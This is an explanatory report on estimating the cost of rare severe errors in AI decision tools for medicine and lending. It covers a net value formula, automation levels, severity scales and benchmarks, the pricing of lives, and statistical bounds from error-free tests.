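# Error costs in high-stakes AI decision tools: how rare severe errors affect deployment in medicine and finance

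## What an AI error costs, and how the parts combine

Hospitals and banks use AI systems to help with decisions, and sometimes to make them: whether a scan shows a tumour, whether a patient may have another 90 days of a blood-pressure drug, whether an applicant gets a loan. Developers often describe the quality of such a system by its accuracy, the share of its outputs that are right. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, which works well enough for comparing spelling checkers but is a poor basis for deciding whether to use a system on patients or with a firm's capital, because a tiny fraction of the mistakes may cause most of the harm.

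A few errors are severe, meaning they can cause death, lasting injury or a loss that threatens a person's or firm's solvency if someone relies on the tool. They include errors of commission, where the tool recommends or does something harmful, and errors of omission, where it fails to recommend or do something the case needed, such as flagging a dangerous drug interaction.

Suppose two tools save the same amount of work. One is wrong in one use out of twenty, and each error leads to a repeated test. The other is wrong in one use out of a hundred thousand, but each error can kill a patient. The second tool may be worth less, even though it makes far fewer errors. To compare them, an evaluator needs to know how often people act on the errors, what happens when they do, how much time and money checking takes, and how the same cases would have gone without a tool.

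### Who acts on the output

An AI error causes harm only when a person or a machine acts on it. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) distinguishes three levels of automation, in which the human decides, the human approves, or the system decides.

The tool only gives advice when a human makes the decision. A radiologist who is unsure about a scan may use an AI reading as a second opinion. A credit analyst may have a tool gather a trading partner's exposures and contracts before judging how much the bank would lose if that partner defaulted.

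When a human must approve the AI's actions, the system prepares each action and waits for approval. Utah is piloting a chatbot from the company Doctronic that renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. In the first phase, a physician must approve each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026). A comparable lending system would prepare loan approvals but need an officer's signature on any loan above $10,000.

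When the system decides, any human review comes after it acts. In Doctronic's second phase, clinicians would review a prescription soon after it went out. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that doctors were still reviewing every order and that the company expected to move to full automation soon. Utah has since approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026). In finance, trading software has long sent orders to market by itself, and in 2012 a faulty software release cost Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes.

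These levels describe only how oversight is arranged on paper. An approver who signs everything stops no errors. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for authorising AI systems, therefore counts human oversight as a safeguard only after someone has measured how well it catches planted errors under a realistic workload.

### The net value formula

The pieces combine as follows:

Net value per use = B − O − Σ p × [i × L + (1 − i) × R]

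B is the benefit of using the tool once, after running costs, compared with the baseline of handling the same case without it. O is the routine cost of oversight, which the operator pays whether or not the output is wrong. Σ means that the remaining terms are calculated separately for each class of error and then added up, because a misspelt name costs far less than a tenfold overdose.

For each class of error, p is the probability that a use of the tool produces one. The influence, i, is the probability that nobody catches the error before it changes what is done. The loss, L, is the harm left after someone has acted on the error, plus the cost of reversing whatever can be reversed. The correction cost, R, is the cost of repairing an error that somebody caught in time, for instance by redoing a calculation. An error therefore costs L with probability i and R with probability 1 − i. Recovering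 a mistaken payment is also a form of correction, but it happens after the action, so its cost counts only toward L.

O and R are easy to confuse, since the same employee may do both jobs. The formal model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) separates them. A worker who delegates a task to AI has to check the output every time, but has to redo the task only when the check finds an error. Checking can cost enough to make a tool lose money. In a worked case in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), each use brings $2.00 of benefit but requires $1.80 of human review and leaves $0.30 of expected loss. The net loss is $0.10 per case, or $21,900 a year at 600 cases a day, and it grows with volume. A scoring rule that left out the review cost had rated the same design ready to scale.

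Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises*, propose a very similar account after comparing ten AI agent platforms at a global bank. They add up labour saved, errors avoided and new revenue, then subtract computing and tools, oversight and expected loss. They suspect that oversight and expected loss often dominate in financial services, so a system can save analysts time and still have negative value if it makes a material misstatement more likely. Their comparison scored vendor demonstrations, so it could not test this hypothesis.

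Srivastava notes that expected losses from different classes of error can be added even when the errors are not independent, provided no loss is counted twice. Dependence does strongly affect how large losses can be in a bad year, which an average does not show.

### Why the baseline has to be the same cases

The baseline is the set of decisions people would have made without the tool, including their errors. It has to cover the same cases the tool handles. A tool that takes only routine renewals will probably have a lower error rate than a clinic that sees everybody, so those rates don't show which would do better with a given patient.

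Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, sort cases by what a clinician concluded with the AI and what the same clinician would have concluded alone. In their invented radiology figures, 200 of every 1,000 patients have cancer. Clinicians miss 55 of these cancers when working alone and 40 when using the AI. This net gain of 15 combines 25 cancers they find because of the AI with 10 they miss because of it. They miss 30 either way.

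Their numbers also show how easily an evaluator can miscount. An evaluator can credit the tool with avoiding all 55 of the baseline's misses and count the 40 that remain against it, or credit only the 25 it prevents and count only the 10 it adds. Both methods give a gain of 15. If the evaluator credits the 25 but counts all 40 against the tool, it appears to cause 15 extra missed cancers. The net value formula uses the full count on both sides. B includes the whole cost of the errors people would have made without the tool, and i covers every AI error that gets through, including those a person working alone would also have made. If a clinician overrules a correct AI reading, the formula treats that as a smaller benefit, not as an AI error.

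People often disagree about the baseline. Critics of the Doctronic pilot objected that the chatbot lacks patients' full health records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) replied that the usual ways of getting a refill often lack them too. Covering clinicians work through queues of refill requests with limited review of each, and in most states pharmacists can extend some prescriptions on dispensing history alone. The memorandum also considers the harm of inaction, citing an estimate that links about 125,000 American deaths a year to people not taking their medication. It concedes that emergency departments are a weak comparison, since a doctor there can examine the patient, and that people who choose an AI service may differ from those who don't.

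This is a fair argument about the information available to each channel, but it does not yet estimate B, because the memorandum gives no error rate for any channel and no figure for how many of those deaths faster renewals would prevent. About three months into the pilot, the state's page on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence on benefits. The old arrangement may also have benefits that nobody recorded. For example, an expiring prescription can bring a patient back to the clinic.

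The early results also look different against a baseline. In the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides for the medical board report that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other, so at least some of the other 9% is the ordinary disagreement one would find between two doctors rather than AI error. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians.

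Here L means the harm to everyone affected, because counting only one party's losses can lead to the wrong decision. In the same radiology example, Lehner and Yeo find that the AI more than doubles the value of the diagnostic outcomes, from 0.18 to 0.40 on their scale. But once they include the blame that falls on a clinic when a review traces a missed cancer to the AI, the clinic's total drops to 0.15, below the original 0.18. A clinic that considered only its own exposure would turn down a tool that helps its patients. A firm whose customers bear the losses could adopt a tool that harms them.

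### A tool with two kinds of error

An imaginary tool brings a $20 benefit each time someone uses it. It makes two kinds of error, one minor and one fatal, and people act on half of the errors of each kind. For now, the costs of oversight and repair, O and R, are zero.

| Error | Probability per use (p) | Influence (i) | Loss if acted on (L) | Expected cost per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 5% | 50% | $50 | $1.25 |
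| Fatal | 1 in 100,000 | 50% | $2 million | $10.00 |

Minor errors are 5,000 times as frequent as fatal ones, but their total expected cost is an eighth as much. Over 100,000 uses, we would expect 5,000 minor errors, and people would act on 2,500 of them at a total cost of $125,000. We would also expect one fatal error, with a 50% chance that people act on it and lose $2 million, for an expected cost of $1 million.

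If the two kinds of error occurred in separate tools, the tool that errs once in 100,000 uses would cost $8.75 more per use than the other, which resolves the oddity from the beginning. A developer who relied on accuracy would prioritize the wrong errors. Removing every minor error would raise accuracy from about 95% to 99.999% and save $1.25 per use, while halving the fatal errors would save $5 per use but raise accuracy by only 0.0005 of a percentage point, too little to show on a dashboard.

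### The three-part decomposition and its assumptions

Srivastava and Sah write the expected loss per decision in a closely related way:

E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

The expected loss is the chance of a system failure (F), times the chance that the failure causes harm (H) at a given level of automation (A, from 0 to 1), times the average severity of that harm (S). For one class of error with no repair cost, this is p × i × L. A is the highest of three scores, which rate who has the authority to decide, how hard it is for a human to override the system, and how slowly people detect a failure. Because A is the highest score and not an average, fast detection cannot make up for a missing override.

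Their worked example is an invented lender that handles 1,000 applications a month. The AI system fails on 3% of them, and a harmful failure costs $50,000 on average. With almost no human involvement, 85% of failures go through, and the expected loss is $1,275 per decision. With human review, 15% go through, and the expected loss falls to $225, although the model is no more accurate. Reviewers cost $100,000 a month, or $100 per decision, which is far less than the $1,050 reduction in expected loss. The example doesn't compare either version with lending without the AI. The version with review still costs $325 per decision in review and expected loss, so it is worth using only if its benefit over lending without the AI is larger than that.

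The decomposition relies on assumptions that hold only in some deployments. It assumes zero loss when no harm occurs, but an error caught in time still costs R. Srivastava and Sah also equate the middle factor with the share of failures that are carried out, which assumes that every such failure does harm. Many wrong prescriptions, however, do no lasting damage. L in the net value formula must therefore be an average over all the errors people act on, including those that do no harm.

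It also assumes that harm requires a failure. In a solo paper nine months later, Srivastava adds two ways harm can happen without one. A system may do exactly what its designers specified and still hurt someone, or a person may misuse it, for example by lying to a chatbot to get a drug. Error rates don't include either kind of harm, so an evaluator has to estimate those losses separately.

An approver is most likely to be misled by assuming that the failure rate stays the same at every level of automation. In the $20 tool, removing the human approver would raise influence from 50% to 100% and the expected cost of the fatal error from $10 to $20, if nothing else changed. But automation can also change which cases the system handles. A renewal service that answers in minutes will attract people who have no regular doctor, and their records may well be the thinnest. One estimate in the Utah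 Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's memorandum puts this group at 22.1% of the state's adults. Srivastava and Sah note that higher volumes can bring up unusual cases that testers never saw, but that a firm planning full automation may test more carefully, which could lower the failure rate. Srivastava's later version drops the assumption and makes all three factors depend on how the system is configured. Evidence gathered while physicians approve every prescription therefore cannot simply be applied to a phase in which they do not.

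Probability and influence can also be linked. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors are disproportionately likely to miss rare targets, so halving p may raise i and make the saving smaller than expected. A per-use figure also hides the effect of volume. In an example from the same paper, AI triples the number of applications reaching a review agency while better screening halves the agency's error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. *Flow-by-Flow* calls such a system more dangerous, which is true by the count of harmful approvals, but the extra applications may also bring more good approvals, and the net value depends on both.

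## Grading errors by severity and putting a price on them

To use the net value formula, one must first decide which errors to count and how bad each one is. People who know the work usually start by listing the ways a wrong or missing output could hurt someone. For a chatbot that renews prescriptions, the list might range from messaging the wrong pharmacy, which takes a phone call to fix, to renewing blood thinners for a patient with a bleeding ulcer. A lender's list might include rejecting good applicants as well as making loans that ruin the borrower. The errors are then sorted into severity grades. Even experts need a procedure for this, because they won't all agree on what an error would do to a patient.

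### Building a severity scale

NOHARM, a 2026 benchmark of medical advice from AI systems, shows how much work a careful severity scale takes. Its developers chose 100 cases across ten specialties from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford Health Care, and changed details that could identify patients. They also wrote ten variants of each case, with changes that should not affect the right answer. Eight language models then proposed good and bad ways to handle each case, and the developers merged duplicates, leaving 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a blood test or starting a steroid.

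Three physicians independently rated every action, giving 12,747 ratings in all. They used a nine-point scale that combines the balance of expected benefits and harms with the World Health Organization's levels of harm. A doctor should take an action scored 7 to 9, so leaving it out is an error of omission. A doctor should not take an action scored 1 to 3, so recommending it is an error of commission. Scores from 4 to 6 carry no harm grade. A score of 1 or 9 indicates a severe error, 2 or 8 a moderate one, and 3 or 7 a mild one. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it that way; otherwise it drops a grade.

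The developers tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so an evaluator who checked only for dangerous recommendations would have missed most of them.

"Potential for severe harm in 24.6% of cases" means that in about a quarter of cases, physicians believe severe harm could result if a doctor followed the advice as a complete plan, adding and removing nothing. It does not mean that a quarter of patients would be injured. The benchmark therefore helps to estimate p in the formula, but it doesn't measure influence, or how often the harm would actually follow, which L depends on. The automatic grader often scored an action as missing when the advice only implied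 it, while the unanimity rule lowered the severe count. The physicians rated only medical harm to the patient, so an unnecessary $3,000 scan could be rated harmless. Doing nothing is a realistic baseline for a patient who cannot get a specialist's opinion, but not for one whose doctor would have called one.

In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) rate each decision separately for clinical validity, from 0 to 2, and potential harm, from 0 to 3. NOHARM combines these two judgements on one scale. A pointless test can be clinically unacceptable but nearly harmless, while a defensible treatment can carry a real risk. Among the AI runs on hospital cardiology cases that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% included a decision with moderate or severe potential harm, but only 24.8% included one that was clinically unacceptable. An evaluator who wants to know how dangerous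 a tool is should therefore rate harm directly. Human graders remain important because, in this study, an AI judge and clinicians disagreed more about harm than about anything else they rated.

NOHARM also includes a randomized study with 101 American physicians. Each wrote plans for six cases, two with ordinary references and no AI, two with a chat window to GPT-5.4, and two with any resources they liked. AI assistance improved the plans, but physicians often left out good recommendations the AI gave them, and they still scored below many AI systems working alone. If they had adopted everything GPT-5.4 suggested, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' actual plans and those of AI working alone.

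The main outcome was a score that rewards good recommendations and penalizes bad ones, with mild, moderate and severe items weighted 1, 8 and 24. A higher score could come from fewer severe errors or from many small improvements. An earlier randomized trial suggests this difference matters. *Better Together* (BIDMC, 2025), an account from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, reports that 3.7% of answers from physicians with a chatbot had the potential for mild-to-moderate harm, compared with 5.3% from physicians without one. The ratings for severe harm were nearly identical in the two groups.

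### Why error counts mislead

Patients who don't prepare properly for a colonoscopy often have to reschedule it. In *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance* (2026), Kaumenova, Chakraborty and colleagues had language models answer simulated patients' questions about diet, medication and timing. Human raters, including medical experts, checked 50 conversations per model. OpenAI's o3 made 17 errors, 11 of them harmful, while Mistral Large made 114, 37 of them harmful.

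The share of a model's errors that are harmful can mislead about how dangerous the model is. Harmful errors made up 65% of o3's errors and 32% of Mistral's, but o3 made fewer than a third as many harmful errors in a similar number of answers. Its share is high because it made so few harmless errors. The total number of errors can also mislead. GPT-4.1 made 28 errors and o3 made 17, but both made the same number of harmful ones.

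Even "harmful" is a broad category. Kaumenova and colleagues used it for any error that could plausibly lead to poor bowel preparation, a breach of medication or fasting rules, or a cancelled procedure. Failing to tell a patient to bring a driver and giving bad advice about diabetes drugs both qualify, though only the bad drug advice is likely to put someone in hospital. An evaluator would have to divide these errors further by severity before using the count to approve a tool.

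Orthodontics is a more extreme example. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked each of five models 100 questions. They found hallucinations, meaning claims or references without support in any source, in 449 of the 500 answers (89.8%). Most of these answers contained references that a database search could not confirm. Only 65 answers (13.0%) contained a hallucination that could change a patient's treatment, such as a detailed description of a protocol that doesn't exist. Across the models, the share of answers with any hallucination ranged from 73% to 100%, but the share with a clinically important one ranged only from 10% to 16%. A buyer who chose the model with the fewest hallucinations would therefore mostly have been selecting for references that could be confirmed.

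Allaf and Ozcan chose the boundary between error grades themselves, so they tested six versions of it. Depending on the version, the overall error rate was between 2.1 and 7.9 times the rate of clinically important errors. Neither rate reflects ordinary use, because 45 of the questions contained an invented device, study or other detail to test whether the model would answer as if it were real. On the other questions, 1.8% of answers were clinically important errors.

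### Prices in money

Severity grades rank errors, but they don't show how many minor errors are as bad as one death. An evaluator needs a common unit to make that comparison, and money is convenient because the benefit and the cost of oversight are often already measured in it.

American regulators price deaths using the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists can observe people trading money against risk when, for example, workers accept higher pay for dangerous jobs.

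Each injury then counts as a fraction of that value. *Crash Cost Methodology* (2026), from FMCSA, the US truck and bus regulator, gives the fractions below. The dollar column shows each fraction of a round $10 million.

| Injury | Fraction of a statistical life | Price at $10 million per life |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.003 | $30,000 |
| Moderate | 0.047 | $470,000 |
| Serious | 0.105 | $1.05 million |
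| Severe | 0.266 | $2.66 million |
| Critical | 0.593 | $5.93 million |
| Fatal | 1 | $10 million |

On this scale, one death is as bad as 333 minor injuries, while NOHARM's weights make a severe error only 24 times as bad as a mild one. The two scales grade severity differently, but they differ mainly in purpose. NOHARM uses its weights because small changes to them barely affected the ranking of models. That is a sensible way to choose weights for a ranking, but they are not estimates of how much worse one injury is than another.

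The prices in the table cover the injury itself. FMCSA adds medical bills, lost work, legal costs, property damage and congestion, which brings the cost of an average fatal crash to about $15.2 million in 2023 dollars. A hospital could estimate L the same way, starting with the harm to the patient and adding the cost of the treatment needed to limit it.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (2008) records a value of $2.5 million for a statistical life in 1993. Its *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) uses $9.6 million for 2015, and inflation explains only part of the rise. The value chosen can determine whether a tool is worth approving. The imaginary $20 tool in the previous section had a net value of $8.75 per use when a fatal error cost $2 million. At $10 million, the expected cost of that error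 rises from $10 to $50 per use, and the tool loses $31.25 per use.

In finance, many losses are already measured in money, but the same amount can be trivial or severe depending on who loses it. A $50,000 mistake hardly matters to a large bank but may close a family restaurant. A severity scale for a financial tool should therefore compare each loss with the savings or capital of whoever bears it. When a loss causes a firm to fail, the price should also include the consequences of the failure, such as lost jobs and frozen client accounts.

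### Health units

Evaluators in medicine often use quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) instead. A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year in a state that people consider half as good counts as 0.5. An error that kills someone who would have had 40 more healthy years loses 40 QALYs. If the error instead leaves that person alive at 0.8 of full health for those 40 years, it loses eight.

Measuring the harm from a tool's errors in years of healthy life makes it easier to compare with the tool's medical benefits, which can be measured in the same unit. But an error that kills an 85-year-old then counts as a much smaller loss than one that kills a 25-year-old, whereas the two deaths count equally under a single value per statistical life.

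Governments have found departures from that single value hard to defend. The Environmental Protection Agency caused an outcry in 2003 when it used a lower value for people over 65. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission told its analysts to test their results with a doubled value of $26 million for children. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026. In its Federal Register (2026) notice, the agency called the evidence thin and objected that a child's value would halve at 18. It also warned that a doubled value could look like a way to inflate the benefits of rules it already wanted. A hospital that chooses its prices for errors after seeing a tool's results invites the same suspicion, so it should write them down beforehand.

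### Relative weights

Some evaluators score each error in points rather than dollars or life years. One example comes from Iyawo, an AI platform for primary health centres in Nigeria, where community health workers decide which patients with a fever need to go to hospital.

Iyawo's first test didn't weigh errors. *IyàwóBench* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 200 synthetic cases, and one author, the platform's founder, set the correct answers. The safety score was the share of emergencies that a model did not send home. All six models scored 100%, including two whose answers the scoring program could almost never read. An unreadable answer counted as safe because it did not send the patient home. A model that sent every patient to hospital would also have scored 100%.

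Gabriel and Olawuyi (2026), in *IyawoBench v2.0*, replaced the score with a cost matrix:

| What the patient needs | Treated at the centre | Referred the same day | Referred immediately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment at the centre | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Same-day referral | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Immediate referral | 20 | 8 | 0 |

The matrix assigns a penalty of 20 points for sending an emergency home and 1 point for a needless same-day referral. The average over all cases is the model's expected deployment cost, and a model counts as viable if its average is below 1.5. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, sent none of the 100 emergencies home, but it gave 77 of them a same-day referral when they needed emergency care immediately. That delay can be fatal for a patient with meningitis. The safety score did not reflect this failure, but the model's average penalty under the matrix is about 3.8, which is above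 the viability threshold.

The cut-off of 1.5 is much less useful. A rule that refers every patient immediately, without looking at any of them, makes 40 errors at 3 points and 60 at 2, which averages 1.2 over the 200 cases and so counts as "viable". If a needless immediate referral scored 5 points instead of 3, the average would be 1.6 and the rule would fail. Doubling every number in the matrix would also make it fail, although the relative severity of the errors would not change.

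The mix of patients matters just as much. Half the test cases are emergencies, because Gabriel and Olawuyi wanted to stress-test the models. In a clinic where 4% of patients were emergencies and 12% needed a same-day referral, a rule that treated everyone at the centre would have an average cost of 1.4 and pass. A fixed cut-off therefore cannot show whether a tool is worth using. It is better to compare the tool's average cost with that of the health workers' own decisions on the same patients.

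Gabriel and Olawuyi call their weights illustrative and try three sets, each with a different winner. When missed emergencies are weighted most heavily, the best policy is to refer everyone immediately. When needless referrals are weighted heavily, Llama 3.1 8B wins with 1.31, despite its 77 delayed emergencies. With the balanced weights in the table, they report 1.86 for Llama 3.3 70B and 1.91 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Those two figures don't follow from the published matrix and error counts, which give 0.9 to 1.0 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.7 to 0.9 for Claude. The recalculated figures reverse the order and put both models below the cut-off. The choice of weights still affects which option wins, but this ranking isn't a reliable basis for choosing a model.

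Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* deals with the problem of blanket referral more directly. It assigns a penalty of 7 to a missed serious case and 1 to a needless escalation. On its scale, a perfect model scores 100 and a rule that flags every patient as a possible heart attack scores 0. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scores 73.5. That is far better than the rule, which needs no AI, but the score doesn't show whether the model does better than a doctor.

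Points can also hide a price that nobody would defend. Suppose a needless same-day trip costs a Nigerian patient and the health system $40. A weight of 20 then puts the cost of sending an emergency home at $800. According to Gabriel and colleagues, more than 20% of patients with bacterial meningitis or severe sepsis die without prompt hospital treatment. For those patients, the weight implies that a life is worth less than $4,000. An official Nigerian value for a life might well be lower than an American one, but it is very unlikely that anyone who chose 20 had $4,000 in mind. Converting a few weights into money is a quick way to catch this problem.

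### Whether to price a life at all

Many people object to pricing errors this way because they believe a life should not be traded for saved staff time, and a patient harmed by a chatbot never agreed to the exchange. The value of a statistical life does not fully resolve this objection, since it is based on small risks that people accept for themselves, often for pay, while a hospital that adopts an AI tool imposes risks on others. The amount people will pay to reduce a risk also depends on how much money they have, so a value based on local incomes would put a lower price on errors in poor districts.

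The usual reply is that any threshold for acting on a risk implies a price, even if nobody states it. Anyone who approves the $20 tool at its stated error rates is pricing a death below $3.75 million, because at any higher figure the tool would be a net loss. Stating the price lets patients and regulators dispute it.

The reply's arithmetic is correct, but it does not show that any particular price is fair, or that a large enough saving can justify any number of deaths. An approver can take both points into account by calculating the result at several prices, say $3 million, $10 million and $15 million, and reporting the expected deaths next to the total. If the tool is worth using at all three prices, the dispute about the exact figure does not affect the decision. If the answer changes with the price, the decision-makers should know that it depends on a moral judgement and not on the quality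 of the software.

### Who bears each cost

False alarms are easy to leave out because they often cost the operator little. When a triage tool sends a healthy patient to hospital, the patient loses a day's wages and someone sicker may wait longer for a bed, but the clinic that used the tool may notice nothing. Kaumenova and colleagues tested a filter that replaced suspect answers with advice to contact the patient's own clinic. It cut Mistral Large's rate of harmful answers from 13.1% to 4.4%, but o3's only from 4.3% to 3.9%. They did not count needless deferrals as errors, although each would mean a phone call for the patient to make and a member of staff to answer.

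Wrongly refused customers are even less visible. Suppose a lender earns $1,000 on a loan that a customer repays and loses $10,000 on one that defaults. Turning away a good applicant costs the lender $1,000, but an applicant who needed the money to replace a delivery van may lose their business, which makes the refusal a severe error by the definition used here. The lender's records include every default but not what happened to the people it refused, so a tool tuned on those records will tend to refuse too many applicants.

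Evaluators can avoid double counting by listing the costs to the patient or customer, the operator and everyone else separately before adding them up. If a hospital pays an injured patient $500,000 in compensation, the payment moves part of the loss from the patient to the hospital, and only the legal fees are an extra cost. An evaluator who counts the full cost of the injury and then adds the payment has counted $500,000 twice. Similarly, some of the money a faulty trading algorithm loses goes to the firms on the other side of its trades. The firm using the algorithm should count the whole loss when deciding what it can survive. A regulator would subtract the other firms' gains, then add the harm to clients and markets if the firm collapsed.

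## Estimating how often severe errors occur

The imaginary $20 tool's rate of one fatal error in 100,000 uses is an assumption. The approver of a real tool has to estimate the rate, often from tests in which no fatal error occurred.

Suppose a prescribing tool recommends a lethal dose once in 50,000 uses. A developer who tests it on 1,000 cases has a 2% chance of seeing the error. The other 98% of the time, the tool gets the same score as one that never makes this error. Even a test of 50,000 cases would miss it 37% of the time. Accuracy reflects the common errors, which may have different causes, so a tool that improves from 97% to 99% may be no less likely to recommend the lethal dose.

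### The rule of three

A test with no severe errors does at least limit how common they can be. If each case has the same probability p of a severe error, and the cases are independent, the chance that n cases in a row are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this "rule of three" in their 1983 paper "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?"

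Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, cautioned surgeons that a complication can still occur even if a series reports none. They calculated upper bounds on the risk for published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the series, the upper bound ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations.

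| Rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Cases needed if one error turns up | Chance that 1,000 cases miss an error this common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 0.004% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 150,000 | 237,000 | 98% |

These figures use 95% confidence, which means that a tool with an error rate above the bound would pass such a test less than 5% of the time. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Neither percentage is the probability that the tool is safe.

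The more harm a missed error does, the lower the error rate an evaluator needs to demonstrate. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) works out when someone could reasonably stop checking AI drafts. In one example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and dealing with one that slips through takes ten hours. Checking is then worthwhile unless fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. Showing that the rate is that low takes 352 audited drafts of the same kind with no errors. If a missed error took 100 times as long to deal with, the same formula would require about 36,000.

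### Zero injuries in 1,469 records

A safety review that finds no injuries can still leave the injury rate uncertain, as a study from Kenya shows. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had asked an AI tool for advice. Follow-up found no patients injured by the advice. If that means no injuries in 1,469 cases, the upper bound on the injury rate is about 1 in 490. Clinicians used the tool in 36,670 consultations over the three months, so the result is compatible with anywhere from zero to about 75 injuries.

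But the clinics' quality team checked follow-up records only for the 115 visits in which a reviewer had flagged potentially harmful advice. The bound of 1 in 490 therefore assumes that the advice hurt none of the other 1,354 patients. That requires the reviewers to have recognized every dangerous recommendation, even though most records had only one reviewer. The bound also assumes that an injured patient would show up in the clinics' records, but some may have gone to a hospital instead.

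The sampling was better, since the visits were chosen at random and had the same mix of ages as the full set. However, they all involved the most detailed of the tool's four prompts, and the reviewers assessed only the first answer in each visit. Extending the result to all 36,670 consultations assumes that the other prompts and later answers were equally safe. The records were also not fully independent, because the same clinicians and clinics appear repeatedly. Agweyu and colleagues assumed when planning their sample that this could halve the information in it. If it did, the bound rises to about 1 in 245, or 150 injuries across all the consultations.

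This bound is on the injury rate, not on p, the rate of dangerous advice. Reviewers found a major safety concern in 37 answers (2.5%), but a single reviewer flagged ten of them, and a later audit found that many were judgement calls. Clinicians decided whether to follow the advice, so the injury rate would not apply to a version that acted without them.

Comparing injury rates with the baseline takes even more patients, because some people are hospitalized or die whether or not their clinician uses AI. A later randomized trial in the same clinics, reported in Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues' *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), enrolled 9,691 patients. In the group with AI, 14 patients died or were hospitalized, compared with 17 in the group without it. The confidence interval for the tool's effect ranges from 70% lower odds of these outcomes to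 94% higher. Simulations suggested that detecting modest differences in events this rare would take more than 100,000 patients.

### Learning more from fewer cases

Few hospitals can wait until a tool has handled 150,000 cases without a severe error. Evaluators have several ways to estimate the rate of such errors from fewer cases, but each relies on an assumption they must defend.

One way to estimate the rate of severe errors is to test the dangerous cases heavily and then weight the results by how common those cases are in practice. Suppose 2% of a prescription renewal service's patients take blood thinners, and only they can suffer a fatal dosing error. If a test on 3,000 of these patients produces no fatal errors, the rate among them is at most 1 in 1,000. Since they account for 2% of uses, the overall rate is at most 1 in 50,000. Establishing that bound with randomly chosen patients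 would take 150,000 cases. This saving in tests depends on the other 98% of patients not being at risk. If they could also suffer a fatal error, testing 3,000 of them without one would show only that the overall rate is at most about 1 in 1,000.

The Kenyan trial sampled in this way. Experts reviewed 1,000 outputs that came with a red alert, the tool's most serious warning about what a clinician had written. They judged 11 unsafe and inappropriate, and another 31 somewhat so. Reviewing red alerts is a sensible way to look for dangerous advice, but it cannot find some of the tool's worst omissions, because the tool raises no alert when it misses a danger entirely.

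Near misses, or errors caught in time, are much more common than injuries and can warn of them. Suppose pharmacists catch 40 tenfold overdoses in 100,000 prescriptions written with AI. If they catch 95% of such errors, they missed about two more, but if they catch 80%, they missed ten. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the catch rate, which the pharmacy can measure only by planting errors or rechecking a sample. Staff also tend to catch doses that look odd, so a wrong dose that looks normal may never enter the near-miss count, although it may be more likely to kill someone.

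An evaluator may also have prior knowledge about the error rate, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how to use Bayes' rule to combine it with a test that found no errors. In its example, 167 patients receive a new contrast dye for X-rays, and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. But an older dye causes such a reaction in 0.15% of patients, so someone might expect about the same rate from the new dye and be 95% sure that the new dye's rate is below 0.75%. Mathematically, that belief is equivalent to having already seen 0.042 reactions in 28 patients. Adding the 167 patients without reactions gives 0.042 in 195, an average estimate of 0.022%, and lowers the upper bound to 0.11%.

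The result depends heavily on the prior belief. Even among priors that statisticians regard as neutral, the upper bound in this example ranges from almost zero to 1.8%. The old dye was at least a plausible guide to the new one, but a hospital that bases its prior on doctors' error rates assumes that the AI fails about as often as doctors do, which the test was partly meant to find out. The hospital should repeat the calculation with a more pessimistic prior and see whether the decision changes.

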